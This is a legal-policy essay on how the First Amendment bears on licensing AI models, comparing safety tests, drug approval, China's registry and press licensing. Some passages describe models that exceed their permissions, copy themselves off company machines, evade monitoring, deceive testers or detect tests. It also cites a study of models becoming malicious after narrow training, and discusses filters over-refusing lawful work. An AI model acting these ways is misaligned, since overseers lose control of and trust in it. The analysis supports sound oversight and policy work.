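Developers would start with *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011). Vermont had barred pharmacies from selling a doctor's prescribing records for use in drug marketing without the doctor's consent. The state argued that it was regulating conduct, and another court had treated such records as a commodity like beef jerky. The Supreme Court struck down the law because it singled out marketing and the people who do it. The Court wrote that "the creation and dissemination of information are speech", which would help a developer whose model the government calls a mere product. But it also accepted that laws about conduct may burden speech incidentally, as when a city's ban on outdoor fires stops someone from burning a flag.

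In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), an Arizona town allowed "ideological" signs of up to 20 square feet but limited signs directing people to church services and similar events to six square feet. The Court applied strict scrutiny because the limits depended on what a sign communicated, and it held that the town's harmless motives were irrelevant. It added that a rule can be content-based even if it defines speech by its function or purpose. A developer could use that point to challenge a ban on answers that "enable" an attack.

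The Court later limited *Reed* in *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (2022), a case about rules that treated billboards differently depending on whether they advertised something on the same site. It held that a rule is not content-based merely because an official has to read a sign to apply it. This helps the government, because testers have to read much of what a model writes. That reading alone does not make a safety test content-based, though what the testers are looking for could.

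The closest precedent is *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), which concerned the ban on material support for terrorist groups. The government argued that the ban regulated only conduct. The Court answered that whether the plaintiffs could speak to the groups "depends on what they say". They could share general knowledge but could not teach a "specific skill", such as how to use international law. Cole (2013), who argued the case for the plaintiffs, points out that all the justices rejected the government's argument. The majority still upheld the ban, deferring to the government's judgment about how terrorist groups use outside help. Developers could therefore cite *Holder* to argue for a demanding standard, and the government could cite it to argue that safety tests meet that standard. Cole calls the standard strict scrutiny, though the opinion refers only to "a more demanding standard"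 than the one in *O'Brien*.

One way to reconcile these rulings is to look at how the harm would happen. A license resembles a rule about conduct if the model's output goes straight to a computer that then does the damage, but it regulates content if the output must first inform or persuade a reader. The Second Circuit drew a similar line when it upheld the order against posting a program for unlocking DVDs.

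### Five conditions for a license

The table applies these cases to five conditions that Congress might attach to a license, from the least to the most dependent on content.

| Condition | What the tester measures | Does refusal depend on a message? | Likely scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting the weights from theft | Whether a hacker or a disloyal employee could copy them | No | Intermediate, or none under *Arcara* |
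| Limited ability to break into computers | Whether the model gets into test machines | Mostly no | Intermediate |
| Safe behavior when acting autonomously | Whether the model exceeds its permissions, copies itself or evades monitoring | Mostly no | Intermediate |
| Refusal to give weapons instructions | Whether the answers would help someone build a weapon | Yes | Strict, but the condition might survive |
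| Political neutrality or limits on persuasion | The opinions in the answers, or how far they change readers' minds | Yes | Strict, and almost certainly fatal |

To protect models from theft, Smith suggests that developers control who can reach a model, guard against disloyal employees and build protections for the weights into the hardware. An inspector could check all of this without reading any of the model's output. But a developer that wants to release an open-weight model can't keep the weights secret, so a theft rule would ban it from publishing them, and a court would have to decide whether publishing weights is speech.

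To test whether a model can break into computers, a tester could let it attack a copy of a company's network and record whether it reaches a protected file. The result would be the same whether the model's notes were in English or Chinese, and whether they praised or insulted the president. Mark and Scher list several rulings in which courts sided with the government because it was regulating what software did, including cases about nuclear simulation software and files for 3D-printed guns. Some of those courts never decided whether the software was speech.

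A hacking test is more content-based if it counts a model's explanations of vulnerabilities as well as its successful break-ins. Amazon's researchers got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities, and a security engineer might use such a list to fix them. If officials refused a license because a model can describe flaws, the developer could cite *Sorrell* and argue that the government was suppressing information. A test that counts only successful break-ins would be easier to defend, but it would miss a model that coaches a human hacker.

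To test how a model acts autonomously, the tester gives it a long task and watches what it does. The model might use a password nobody gave it or switch off the software that monitors it. Mark and Scher classify such behavior as conduct, and a court would probably agree when the evidence is a log of actions. Testers may also want to read the model's written reasoning for signs of a plan to deceive them. That need not make the test content-based, because the Supreme Court confirmed in *Wisconsin v. Mitchell* (1993) that prosecutors may use a defendant's words to prove motive. The government's position would be weaker if graders refused a license solely because the model had made statements they considered dishonest.

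To test whether a model gives weapons instructions, the tester asks it for help making a weapon such as a nerve agent and grades the answer. Mark and Scher argue that preventing such answers is closer to banning conduct than to banning speech, but they also think that filtering them out would probably be content-based. *Holder* supports the view that filtering is content-based, since teaching someone to make a nerve agent conveys a specific skill.

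A more elaborate test would not avoid the problem. Testers could have novices attempt laboratory work with the model's help and count the steps they complete. The result would be physical, but the novices would have succeeded because of what the model told them. *Holder* relied on *Cohen v. California*, in which the state had convicted Paul Cohen of disturbing the peace for wearing a jacket with an obscenity on it. The law covered all kinds of disturbances, but the Court applied rigorous scrutiny because the state had applied the law to Cohen for his message.

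This condition could survive strict scrutiny. The government has a compelling interest in preventing mass murder, and *Holder* suggests that judges would defer to its experts on how terrorists might use the instructions. The condition would also have to be narrow. Mark and Scher recommend specifying exactly which information is too dangerous, using the risk frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic as templates. They also note that the Supreme Court does not require a perfect fit. The government's case would be weakest where a library or an older model offers the same help. The FRONTIER Act's exception for information available elsewhere would cover help from a library but not from an older model.

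A safety test could ask a model about abortion and taxes and score how far its answers lean left or right. Another could measure how many people change their minds after talking to it. Either way, officials would decide which opinions are balanced or how convincing an argument is allowed to be. The Supreme Court rejected this in *Sorrell*: "Fear that speech might persuade provides no lawful basis for quieting it." Congress has more room to act against fraud, such as a model that poses as a bank to get people's passwords, because the First Amendment does not protect fraud.

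A neutrality test is plausible. In July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet a standard of "ideological neutrality". The government has more freedom as a customer than as a regulator, so the order does not show that a license could impose the same standard on models offered to the public. In the newsletter that Encode republished, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said officials could probably regulate some aspects of safety without raising speech concerns, but that "at some point you might" raise them. Most of the difficulty in separating conduct from content begins with weapons instructions.

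A single law can combine several of these conditions. The FRONTIER Act, for example, covers both a model's own cyberattacks, which are conduct, and help with biological weapons, which usually consists of information. A court could apply intermediate scrutiny to an order based on the cyberattacks and strict scrutiny to one based on the weapons help. Officials who rely on both dangers should make a separate finding for each, so that the order can stand if a judge rejects one finding.

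### How safety training changes lawful answers

Even a test that ignores messages can change what a model says, because developers will retrain the model or add filters to pass it. Mark and Scher take this objection seriously. They cite a 2025 experiment in which Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models to write insecure code. Some of the models also became malicious and deceptive in conversations unrelated to code. Mark and Scher also cite research on political slant in language models and report that safety training can make some biases worse.

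The coding experiment supports the objection only indirectly. The researchers trained the models to do something harmful, so the result shows that narrow training can have broad effects, but not that safety training suppresses lawful opinions. Fable provides more direct evidence. The classifier that Anthropic added during its dispute with the Commerce Department also blocked harmless coding work more often, so a government demand about hacking prevented users from getting some lawful output.

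A filter that seems accurate can still block many more lawful requests than attacks. Suppose people send a model a million coding requests, of which 100 are attempts to write attack code. A filter that catches 99% of the attempts and wrongly stops 1% of everything else would block 99 attacks and 9,999 lawful requests, or about 101 lawful requests for every attack. These figures are invented, but the imbalance is typical of any search for something rare.

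Mark and Scher reply that safety tests are meant to prevent catastrophic misuse, and that developers could probably reduce the side effects as they understand their models better. The government has a stronger reply under *O'Brien* and *Sorrell*, which hold that a rule about conduct may burden speech incidentally. Side effects alone therefore do not make a hacking test content-based. They matter later, when the court asks whether the rule burdens much more speech than necessary. If a better filter would stop the same attacks while blocking only 1,000 lawful requests, the government would have trouble defending a rule that required the worse filter.

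An agency can reduce this risk by setting the result a model must achieve and letting the developer choose the method. If officials prescribe a particular filter or training method, they become more responsible for the lawful answers the model then withholds. The agency could also require developers to report how often their models refuse harmless requests, which would give a judge some evidence of how many lawful answers are being withheld.

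Officials might choose a safety test because they know that passing it will shift a model's politics. *Sorrell* gives the hypothetical example of a government that tries to stop an upcoming demonstration by requiring two years' notice for every parade. The law looks neutral, but its purpose makes it unconstitutional. A developer could make the same argument against a safety test, but would need evidence of the officials' intent.

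### China's registration system

China already reviews generative AI services before the public can use them, and its reviewers judge political content. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which seven agencies issued in July 2023, require providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilize people to undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with the government. Article 4 requires providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbids content that incites people to subvert state power.

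Regulators turned these values into test scores. A 2024 technical standard, TC260-003, required developers to prepare at least 500 questions that a model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. On a sample from each set, the model had to refuse at least 95% of the forbidden questions and no more than 5% of the permitted ones. The permitted questions had to cover subjects such as China's political system and history, so a developer could not pass by making its model avoid politics. Mark and Scher cite the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 as an example of real censorship because it asks users to change the subject when they bring up the Tiananmen Square protests.

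China's AI registry began as a light requirement that applied after launch, according to *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026). Regulators then started withholding approval until they were satisfied with a model's safety and ideology, which turned registration into licensing. Loesel, who writes for the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, fears that the United States could follow. One administration might ask a developer to show that its model won't help build a cyberweapon, and a later one might demand to know why the model disagrees with federal policy.

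China's experience supports only part of this argument. It is better evidence that a duty to register can become a duty to get approval than that officials will gradually add ideology to a neutral test for weapons or hacking. The 2023 rules included the political standard from the start. American developers could also sue over a political condition and would very probably win. But a developer that needs approval soon might quietly adjust its model instead, the kind of self-censorship that worried the Court in *Lakewood*.

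### Licensing data centers, training runs or companies

Congress could try to avoid these problems by requiring a license at an earlier stage. In Smith's example, Microsoft would need a license for the data centers where OpenAI trains its models, and OpenAI would need one license to train a frontier model there and another to deploy it. Congress could require the first two licenses without requiring the one for deployment.

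A data center license is the easiest to defend. Inspectors would check the building's physical security and its protections against hackers, much as a fire inspector checks wiring. *Arcara* suggests that the First Amendment would not apply at all. But *Arcara* relied partly on the bookseller's ability to move, and moving would not help a developer if every sufficiently large data center needed the same license. Developers would also argue that the law singled them out, as Minnesota's tax on ink and paper singled out newspapers. The government could answer that large data centers also run weather forecasts and train models that predict protein shapes.

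Officials licensing a training run would have little content to judge, since the model wouldn't exist yet. They could check the developer's security and its plans for testing the model during training. But if they told the developer to leave virology papers out of the training data, they would be choosing material by its subject, and a court would probably apply strict scrutiny.

Refusing permission to train also has a larger effect on speech than refusing permission to release. The public would lose every harmless conversation with a model that might have turned out to be safe, and nobody could test the model to find out. A license granted before training cannot replace later tests, because nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. Smith suggests that officials could make a deployment license depend on how safely the developer trained the model. That would again bar release without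 a license, which raises the same First Amendment questions.

Licensing the company may be the most dangerous option for free speech, even though it looks neutral. Officials could examine a company's owners, finances and security record without reading any output, and *TikTok* supports rules about who controls a company when Congress has identified a specific danger. But revoking the license could take all of a company's models off the market at once, and a vague standard such as "trustworthiness" would let officials punish a company for its politics. A developer would point out that such a license resembles the ones England once required of printers.

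If Congress licensed data centers on the condition that they train only models that refuse to give weapons instructions, a court would treat that condition much as it would in a license to release a model. A license required before training avoids strict scrutiny only if its conditions concern matters such as security, ownership and computing power. Such conditions could prevent thefts and help officials track large training runs, but they would not establish whether a finished model can help someone make a pathogen.

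### Models that stay inside the company

A license required only for release also leaves a developer free to use a dangerous model internally, where Toner thinks many of the worst risks arise. A company might have the model write most of the company's code, or let it run experiments on the next model with little supervision. The model could try to copy itself from the company's computers to other machines before anyone applied for a license.

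This gap could also weaken the government's case in court. In *Reed*, the town defended its limits on directional signs as keeping the streets safe and attractive, but it allowed other signs that caused the same problems. The Court concluded that the limits covered too little to be narrowly tailored. A developer could similarly argue that licensing release does not really address the risk of a model escaping human control, since the model can escape before release. The argument would be weaker against a rule meant to keep a model away from criminals, who usually can't use it until the company releases it. It would also matter less under intermediate scrutiny, which allows a looser fit between a rule and its purpose.

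Toner would rather give regulators an advisory role before release than a veto. In the newsletter, she gave the example of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, which could have used early access to Mythos to help critical infrastructure companies prepare their defenses. Such advice would not be a prior restraint if the developer could still launch whenever it chose. But a company could also ignore the advice and use a dangerous model internally.

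Congress could instead regulate internal use directly, as the SAFE Act and the emergency power in the FRONTIER Act would. Such a rule would be easier to defend under the First Amendment than a ban on release. The claim courts are most likely to accept, the right to receive a model's outputs, would mostly disappear because the public has no established right to read what a model writes for a company's own engineers. The company could still object that its researchers use the model to write and share ideas, but limiting what the model may do without supervision would interfere with that much less than banning its use.

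The rule would be harder to enforce than a ban on release, because officials might not know that an internal model exists. SAFE would address this by placing government evaluators inside the companies.

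## How drug approval works and how far it fits AI models

In the spring of 2026, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an order that would require advanced AI systems to be "proven safe" before release. He compared the idea to the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) review of medicines. Castro's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, an article for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, reports that the White House later seemed to back away from the idea. Supporters of licensing like the comparison because hardly anyone objects to making companies get permission before selling a new drug, or calls that censorship. But the comparison can help the government in court only if it holds for a product that produces text.

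### How a drug reaches the market

In 1937, an American drug company began selling a liquid form of a common treatment for strep throat. The company had checked the liquid's flavor, appearance and smell but not its toxicity, and it contained a poison found in antifreeze. The FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to collect the remaining bottles, but more than 100 people died. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, as Salvador recounts in *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier models.

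Under the 1938 law, a company could start selling a new drug if the FDA did not object within 60 days. In 1960, FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey had doubts about thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. She repeatedly found the application incomplete and asked for more data, and each time the 60 days began again. She was still holding the drug back when doctors abroad discovered that it caused severe birth defects. In 1962, Congress extended the review period to 180 days, required proof that a drug works, and barred companies from selling a new drug until the FDA approved it.

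A new drug now goes through these steps, most of which the FDA and the Florida Department of Health describe in guides for the public:

1. The company tests the drug in the laboratory and on animals, then files an investigational new drug application. It may begin human trials after 30 days unless the FDA orders it to hold off.
2. In Phase 1, a few dozen volunteers take the drug so that researchers can find a tolerable dose and watch for side effects.
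3. In Phase 2, hundreds of patients take part, and researchers compare those who get the drug with those who get a placebo or an existing treatment.
4. In Phase 3, usually with thousands of patients, researchers try different doses, combinations with other drugs, and a wider range of people.
5. The company submits a new drug application with all the animal and human data and a description of how it makes the drug. The FDA has 60 days to decide whether the application is complete enough to review.
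6. FDA experts review the application. The agency aims to finish at least 90% of standard reviews within 10 months, and priority reviews within six. If the drug has a new active ingredient, the clock starts after the 60-day check, so the totals are about 12 months and eight.
7. If the FDA approves the drug, it also approves the label, which gives the use, the dose and the warnings.
8. Once the drug is on sale, the company sends in regular safety reports. The FDA can add warnings or withdraw its approval.

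The trials take most of the time. According to Salvador, a single phase can last anywhere from a few months to four years.

The company bears the burden of proof throughout. If the evidence is inconclusive, the FDA must refuse the application, even if nobody has shown that the drug is dangerous.

Under the test described in FDA's *Drug Approval Process*, a drug is "safe" if its health benefits outweigh its known risks. A chemotherapy drug that causes vomiting and hair loss can be safe for someone with cancer but unsafe for someone with a headache. A drug is "effective" if well-controlled trials showed that it does what the company says it does for a particular condition. Both terms therefore apply only to a stated use. Doctors may also prescribe an approved drug for other conditions, which is called off-label use. *Freedom of Speech and the FDA's Regulation of Off-Label Drug Uses* (Rogers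 2008) puts off-label use at over a fifth of US prescriptions.

### The same steps for a frontier model

| Step for a drug | Closest equivalent for a model | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Animal tests, then permission for human trials | Tests during training, then permission to let outsiders use the model | A model can do harm before any outsider uses it |
| Phase 1 | A preview for a few vetted users | The people at risk may not be the users |
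| Phases 2 and 3, with a comparison group | Comparing people who have the model with people who have only a search engine | Attackers search for failures and patients don't |
| Application and review | Handing over test results, training records and the weights | A 10-month review could outlast the model |
| Label for a stated use | A list of permitted uses and required safeguards | A general-purpose model has countless uses |
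| Monitoring and withdrawal | Incident reports and an order to cut off access | Nobody can withdraw published weights |

The limited preview of GPT-5.6 for about 20 companies was somewhat like an early drug trial. But a volunteer in a drug trial is told about the risks and accepts them for herself. If one of those companies had used GPT-5.6 to attack a hospital, it would have harmed patients who had never agreed to the risk.

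Trials are also poor at finding rare harms. Suppose none of 3,000 patients has a serious reaction to a drug. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no reactions would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The trial therefore makes a rate above 1 in 1,000 unlikely but does not rule out lower ones. Biotility's *Drug Development Overview* acknowledges that nobody can have complete information about a drug's safety when it is approved. Doctors can accept this because the harm usually affects one patient at a time, and monitoring can detect it.

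Now suppose a model refuses all 3,000 test requests for help with a weapon. If people later send it 200,000 similar requests, the same statistics are consistent with up to about 200 useful answers, and one might be enough. The true number could be much higher, because attackers look for wording that works and share it. Relying on a trial also means assuming that the product behaves the same in testing as in use, but recent models often identify a situation as a possible test.

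The FDA's timetable would be very hard to apply to models. Its standard review period is 10 months, about twice the 153 days between the release of Fable 5 and the announcement of Fable 5.2. Even a six-month priority review would have ended after the newer model came out, and neither period includes the clinical trials.

### Why a model is harder to approve than a drug

Carpenter and Ezell (2024) examine whether approval regulation, in which a company must complete certain experiments to get a license, would suit frontier AI. They conclude that a simple copy of the drug system would be a bad fit for four reasons.

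Drug approval is hard to apply to AI models partly because the product is hard to define. A pill contains a known quantity of a known molecule. An AI company's customer gets a set of weights together with instructions, filters and connections to other software, and the company may change any of these a week later. Fable, for example, returned on July 1 with the same name and a new classifier. If an agency treated every new filter as a new product, developers would delay fixes. If it ignored filters, a developer could win approval with strict ones and loosen them later.

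Another difference is what economists call Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who distinguished dangers whose odds people can estimate from those whose odds they can't. Researchers can count how many patients in a drug trial develop liver damage, but they can't count how many terrorists will use a model that nobody has released. The burden of proof therefore matters far more for AI than for drugs. When nobody can estimate the danger, an agency could justify refusing every model if the developer has to prove safety, but it would struggle to justify refusing any if the government has to prove danger.

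The harm from an AI model may also spread beyond its user. Most drug side effects are limited to the patient who took the drug, although overuse of antibiotics breeds resistant bacteria that infect other people. Software that attacks one network can go on to attack thousands more. A label can warn a patient about drowsiness, but it doesn't protect people who have never used the product.

Finally, drug approval is designed for a single manufacturer who can be held responsible for the product, but many parties share the work of making and using AI. For example, one company trains a model, another connects it to tools, a third sells the result to a bank, and a bank employee tells it what to do.

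Carpenter and Ezell expect better testing methods and lessons from other AI rules to solve some of these problems. Careful drafting could do much to settle how the product is defined and how responsibility is divided. Better tests will help less with the uncertainty, because much of it concerns what people will choose to do.

### Attempts to adapt the system

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, asked former officials, doctors, lawyers and computer scientists whether the country needs an FDA for AI. Many answered, "No, at least not in that exact form." The institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) concludes that drug-style approval works best for finished applications, such as a program that screens job applicants, because someone can specify what the program is for and measure whether it works. General-purpose models are much harder to judge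 because nobody knows all their uses. For these models, the institute suggests looking at financial regulation, which deals with risks to a whole system, and requiring developers to at least document their training data.

Other parts of the drug system would be easier to apply to AI models. Before a trial, the FDA and the company agree on an end point, the result that will count as success. A "surrogate" end point stands in for a result that would take too long to observe. For example, researchers may measure whether a tumor shrinks instead of waiting to see which patients survive. Tests for weapons risk would always need surrogates, because nobody will stage a real attack to see whether the model helped. One possible surrogate is the number of laboratory steps that novices complete, though completing them falls well short of making a weapon.

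The institute also values the knowledge that approval produces. Companies learned how their drugs worked partly because the FDA would not let them sell anything until they found out. The institute thinks a regulator has the most power just before a product goes on sale, when the company most wants its cooperation, and much less afterward. Salvador argues nearly the opposite, that a regulator who can order a product off the market also controls its release in practice. Anthropic's talks with the Commerce Department in June support Salvador's argument, since the department used its power over a model already on sale to get commitments about future ones.

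Funding an AI regulator the way the FDA is funded would be risky. Drug companies pay the FDA fees, and in return the agency agrees to time frames for its reviews. AI Now cites a 2022 estimate that industry fees pay for 65% of the agency's work, although that figure fits its drug program better than the whole agency. An AI regulator with the same arrangement would depend on a handful of developers for money, and losing the goodwill of even one could hurt its budget.

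Salvador's scheme borrows less from drugs than from aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies each new airplane design against a long list of specific requirements, such as how steeply a twin-engine plane must be able to climb after takeoff. It adds special conditions for unusual designs, and the Airbus A380 had 32 of them. Under Salvador's plan, a similar agency would oversee any model that a developer planned to train with more than 10²⁶ operations:

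1. Before training, the developer describes the model, shows that its data centers are secure, and predicts how capable the model will be at several points along the way.
2. During training, the developer tests the model at those points. If it turns out far more capable than predicted, the agency may halt the training.
3. Meanwhile, the agency lists the requirements for release, and the developer plans an experiment for each one.
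4. After training, the developer runs the experiments. Inspectors with full access to the weights repeat a sample of them, ideally without telling the developer which ones.
5. The agency issues a card stating where and how the developer may deploy the model. Testing continues after release.

Running the third step during training would save months compared with the drug process, in which each phase of trials starts only after the previous one ends. The checkpoints would also give the agency some warning before a dangerous model is complete.

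Salvador's list of requirements is the scheme's weak point under the First Amendment because it would cover societal harms such as bias and misinformation as well as catastrophes. To score a model for misinformation, an agency would have to decide which claims are true, which it doesn't have to do when it tests an airplane's rate of climb. A court would probably apply strict scrutiny to that part of the list. The scheme also assumes that developers release a new generation of models every year or two, and that any retraining after the tests would mean repeating a large sample of the tests. Models replace one another within five months, so inspectors would spend much of their time on repeat examinations.

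Critics doubt that adjustments like these can make drug-style approval suitable for AI models. Castro rejects the comparison because a drug physically intervenes in someone's body, while a model is an information product, closer to publishing. He points out that even the narrow rule requiring former national security officials to submit their books for review has led to years of disputes. He also warns about delay, since FAA safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years. The point about publishing is persuasive for a chatbot's answers, but less so for an agent that breaks into a network. Approval can be as slow as it is for aircraft, though Congress could set a much shorter limit for models.

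Londoño also opposes FDA-style approval, which he expects to bring political interference and favors for big companies. Yet he considers it better than the White House's handling of Fable and GPT-5.6. The FDA has to decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks, and Congress oversees it. In his account, the government restricted Fable on verbal evidence, with no report from an expert-led evaluation. A developer might reasonably prefer the formal system because it could at least find out why its model was refused.

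### When the FDA regulates words

Nobody has a constitutional right to sell a chemical as medicine. In *Abigail Alliance v. von Eschenbach* (2007), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that even dying patients have no constitutional right to drugs that have passed only Phase 1 trials. The FDA has done much worse in court when it has restricted what companies may say about their products. Wiersum (2018), in the *Food and Drug Law Journal*, traces a series of defeats to the 1990s, when courts began to protect commercial speech (mainly advertising) more strongly. The FDA lost these cases even though courts review most limits on commercial speech under a form of intermediate scrutiny, which is easier for the government to satisfy than strict scrutiny.

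In *Pearson v. Shalala* (1999), two sellers of dietary supplements wanted to put health claims on their labels, including one that fiber may reduce the risk of colorectal cancer. Such claims needed FDA authorization, which the agency refused because scientists did not sufficiently agree about the evidence. The D.C. Circuit held that the FDA could not suppress a claim that was only potentially misleading without considering whether a disclaimer would fix the problem. It called the government's argument that health claims overwhelm shoppers' judgment "almost frivolous." The court left advance review in place. A year earlier, in *Nutritional Health Alliance v. Shalala*, another appeals court had allowed the FDA up to 540 days to consider a health claim. That is far longer than *Freedman* allows for reviewing films, and it shows that courts tolerate much more control over labels than over films.

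*Thompson v. Western States Medical Center* (2002) concerned pharmacies that mix drugs for individual patients. Congress had excused these drugs from FDA approval as long as the pharmacies did not advertise particular ones. The Supreme Court struck down the advertising ban by five votes to four. It agreed that protecting the approval system was important, but thought the government could have protected it without restricting speech, for example by limiting how much of a drug a pharmacy could make.

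In *United States v. Caronia* (2012), the Second Circuit overturned a sales representative's conviction for conspiring to sell a misbranded drug. He had told a doctor that Xyrem, a narcolepsy drug, could also help with conditions for which the FDA had not approved it. The court reasoned that doctors could lawfully prescribe Xyrem for those conditions and that the prosecutors had treated his speech as the crime.

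A constitutional scholar interviewed in Pew Charitable Trusts' *Constitutional Scholar Explains How First Amendment Applies to Drug and Device Promotion* (2017) argues that people have read *Caronia* too broadly. The usual offense is selling a product for a use that the FDA has not evaluated, and prosecutors may still use the company's words as evidence of what it was selling the product for. Similarly, a regulator could use an AI company's advertisements to decide which tests a model has to pass. If a developer promotes its model for running power plants, officials could test how it runs them.

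In *Nicopure Labs v. FDA* (2019), the D.C. Circuit upheld a federal law that requires e-cigarette makers to get the FDA's permission before selling a new product. They need further permission, supported by evidence, to market it as safer than other tobacco products. The court upheld the system partly because a claim of lower risk helps determine what the product is and which review it needs, and partly because tobacco companies had misled smokers for decades about "light" cigarettes. Congress could cite *Nicopure* if it required developers to provide evidence that a model is safe for children before advertising it that way.

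In all of these cases, the judges could separate the product from the words about it, and nobody argued that fiber, Xyrem or nicotine was a form of expression. A chatbot's customers are paying for its words, most of which are not advertising. *Nicopure* is therefore much less useful to the government for defending regulation of a model's answers than of the company's marketing.

AI Now suggests that an AI regulator should control the sale of a product, not its marketing, to avoid First Amendment problems. That would work for many goods, but requiring a permit to sell a book would be as much a prior restraint as requiring one to advertise it. Controlling sales would also miss most open-weight models, which developers give away.

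### Medical software that gives advice

The closest precedent within the FDA's own work is software whose output is advice. Federal law defines a medical device partly by its intended use, so a program intended to diagnose or treat disease can be a device even if it only displays text. In 2016, Congress exempted some of the software that advises health professionals, known as clinical decision support. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that took its current form on January 29, explains the four conditions a program must meet to be exempt:

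- It does not analyze medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart tracing or continuous glucose readings.
- It works from medical information, such as symptoms, individual test results and published studies.
- It gives its recommendations to a health professional.
- The professional can check the basis for each recommendation, and so does not have to rely mainly on the software.

A program that suggests antibiotics to a doctor based on the patient's symptoms and history can avoid FDA review, unless it also analyzes spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection. Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth condition because the doctor has no time to check its reasoning. The FDA will therefore leave alone a program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking and blood pressure, but not one that predicts a heart attack within the next 24 hours.

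Software that advises patients or their caregivers counts as a device, although the FDA has chosen not to enforce its requirements against some low-risk products. A program could therefore require review if it shows a sentence about an antibiotic to patients, but not if it shows the same sentence to doctors. A general-purpose chatbot probably falls outside these rules if its maker does not offer it for medical use, even if people regularly ask it about their symptoms.

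These rules look like regulation by content, since they apply to advice about disease and not to advice about cooking. The government could answer that it is checking whether an instrument is accurate. A glucose meter also conveys information, and nobody regards approving one as censorship. The comparison works well for software that turns a scan into a measurement, but it is weaker for software that reads published studies and recommends a treatment, because that is much of what a medical textbook does.

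Evans (2024), in *FDA Regulation of Physicians' Professional Speech*, argues that the earlier 2022 version of the guidance violated the First Amendment. She is concerned more with doctors than with software companies. She argues that the FDA was regulating the advice doctors give by restricting the tools they use to form an opinion. She relies on *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (2018), in which the Supreme Court doubted that professional speech is a separate category with less protection.

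Evans thinks Congress was right about which software to exempt from review. Under the 2016 law, the government can bring exempt software back under review only by giving notice, taking comments and finding that the software is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. This puts the burden on the government, as *Freedman* did for films, and suggests that Congress can write such a rule for software without giving up on safety.

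In July 2023, Evans filed the second petition asking the FDA to withdraw the guidance, according to *FDA's guidance for clinical decision support draws second request for withdrawal* (McCarty, 2023). The agency eventually relaxed one of the rules she and others disliked. It had treated software that offers a single recommendation as a device. It now intends not to enforce its requirements for such software if only one option makes medical sense and the software meets the other conditions. The FDA kept its overall approach in the version issued in January 2026, according to the law firm Covington's summary, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

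No court appears to have decided a First Amendment challenge to these rules. The guidance is not formally binding, which makes it hard to challenge, and a company that needs the FDA's clearance for its next product has good reason not to sue. The government can show that it has long reviewed some software whose output is advice, but it can't cite a ruling that such review is constitutional.

### Which parts carry over to expression

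The FDA's main test, whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks, is the part of drug approval that fits AI models worst. AI Now wants regulators to ask what benefits an AI system offers society, which is a sensible question for a program that reads X-rays. For a chatbot, officials would have to decide how much its poems, arguments and jokes are worth. In *United States v. Stevens* (2010), a case about videos of animal cruelty, the government proposed deciding whether speech is protected by weighing its value against its social costs, an idea the Supreme Court called "startling and dangerous".

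The burden of proof is almost as difficult, because drug law puts it on the company and *Freedman* puts it on the censor. Kelsey was right to keep thalidomide off the American market by restarting the review period, but it would be unconstitutional for a censor to use the same tactic against a film.

Congress can make different choices for different things a model does. When a program has several functions, the FDA already assesses the safety and effectiveness of only those that make it a device, and the exempt functions stay exempt. This is a precedent for licensing only a model's actions on other computers, although a single set of weights is harder to divide than a medical program with separate features.

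| Part of drug approval | For what a model does to other computers | For what a model tells people |
|---|---|---|
| Tests with end points agreed in advance | Suitable | Suitable if the tests do not score opinions |
| Record-keeping, inspections and incident reports | Suitable | Mostly suitable, though forced disclosure can raise its own speech claims |
| Company must prove safety | Probably lawful | Doubtful under *Freedman* |
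| Officials weigh benefits against risks | Probably lawful | Almost certainly unlawful |
| No release until the agency acts | Probably lawful with a reasonable time limit | Doubtful without a short deadline and a quick court ruling |
| Company must support its safety claims | Lawful for advertising | Does not extend to the model's own answers |

The right-hand column assumes that a court regards the release of a chatbot as protected expression.

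The most useful part of drug law for a cautious drafter may be the rule for starting human trials, the first permission a company needs. The company files its evidence, and the trials may begin after 30 days unless the FDA stops them and gives its reasons. A similar rule for models could allow a limited release after 30 days unless the agency objected, then a wider one if no serious problem appeared. For a model that produces expression, Congress would still need to add *Freedman*'s court procedures, which drug law lacks.

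## Licenses for presses, broadcasters, financial advisers and therapists

Drug approval is an imperfect guide for licensing chatbots because pills are not expression. Governments have also licensed businesses that deal mainly in words, including printing, broadcasting, financial advice and therapy. American courts that have upheld such licenses have usually relied on one of four justifications: the business uses a scarce resource, it has a personal relationship with a client, its words work like commands to a machine, or the rules don't depend on content.

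### Printing presses and newspapers

England's Licensing Act of 1662 controlled both printing presses and what people printed on them. It capped master printers at 20, with a few exceptions, and assigned the approval of books by subject. Senior judges approved law books, a secretary of state approved books on history and politics, and the Archbishop of Canterbury or the Bishop of London approved books on religion, philosophy and medicine.

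The House of Commons gave mostly practical reasons for letting the Act lapse in 1695. The Act let the Stationers' Company, the guild of London printers and booksellers, block harmless books, and it banned "offensive" books without defining the word. Critics of AI licensing similarly object to the power it could give incumbents and to vague standards.

The jurist William Blackstone drew on this history in his *Commentaries* (1769), where he wrote that freedom of the press means having no restraint before publication, although the state may punish a harmful publication afterward. He objected that a licenser would settle every disputed question in learning, religion and government according to his own prejudices. American courts now protect much that Blackstone would have let the state punish, but they share his distrust of licensers.

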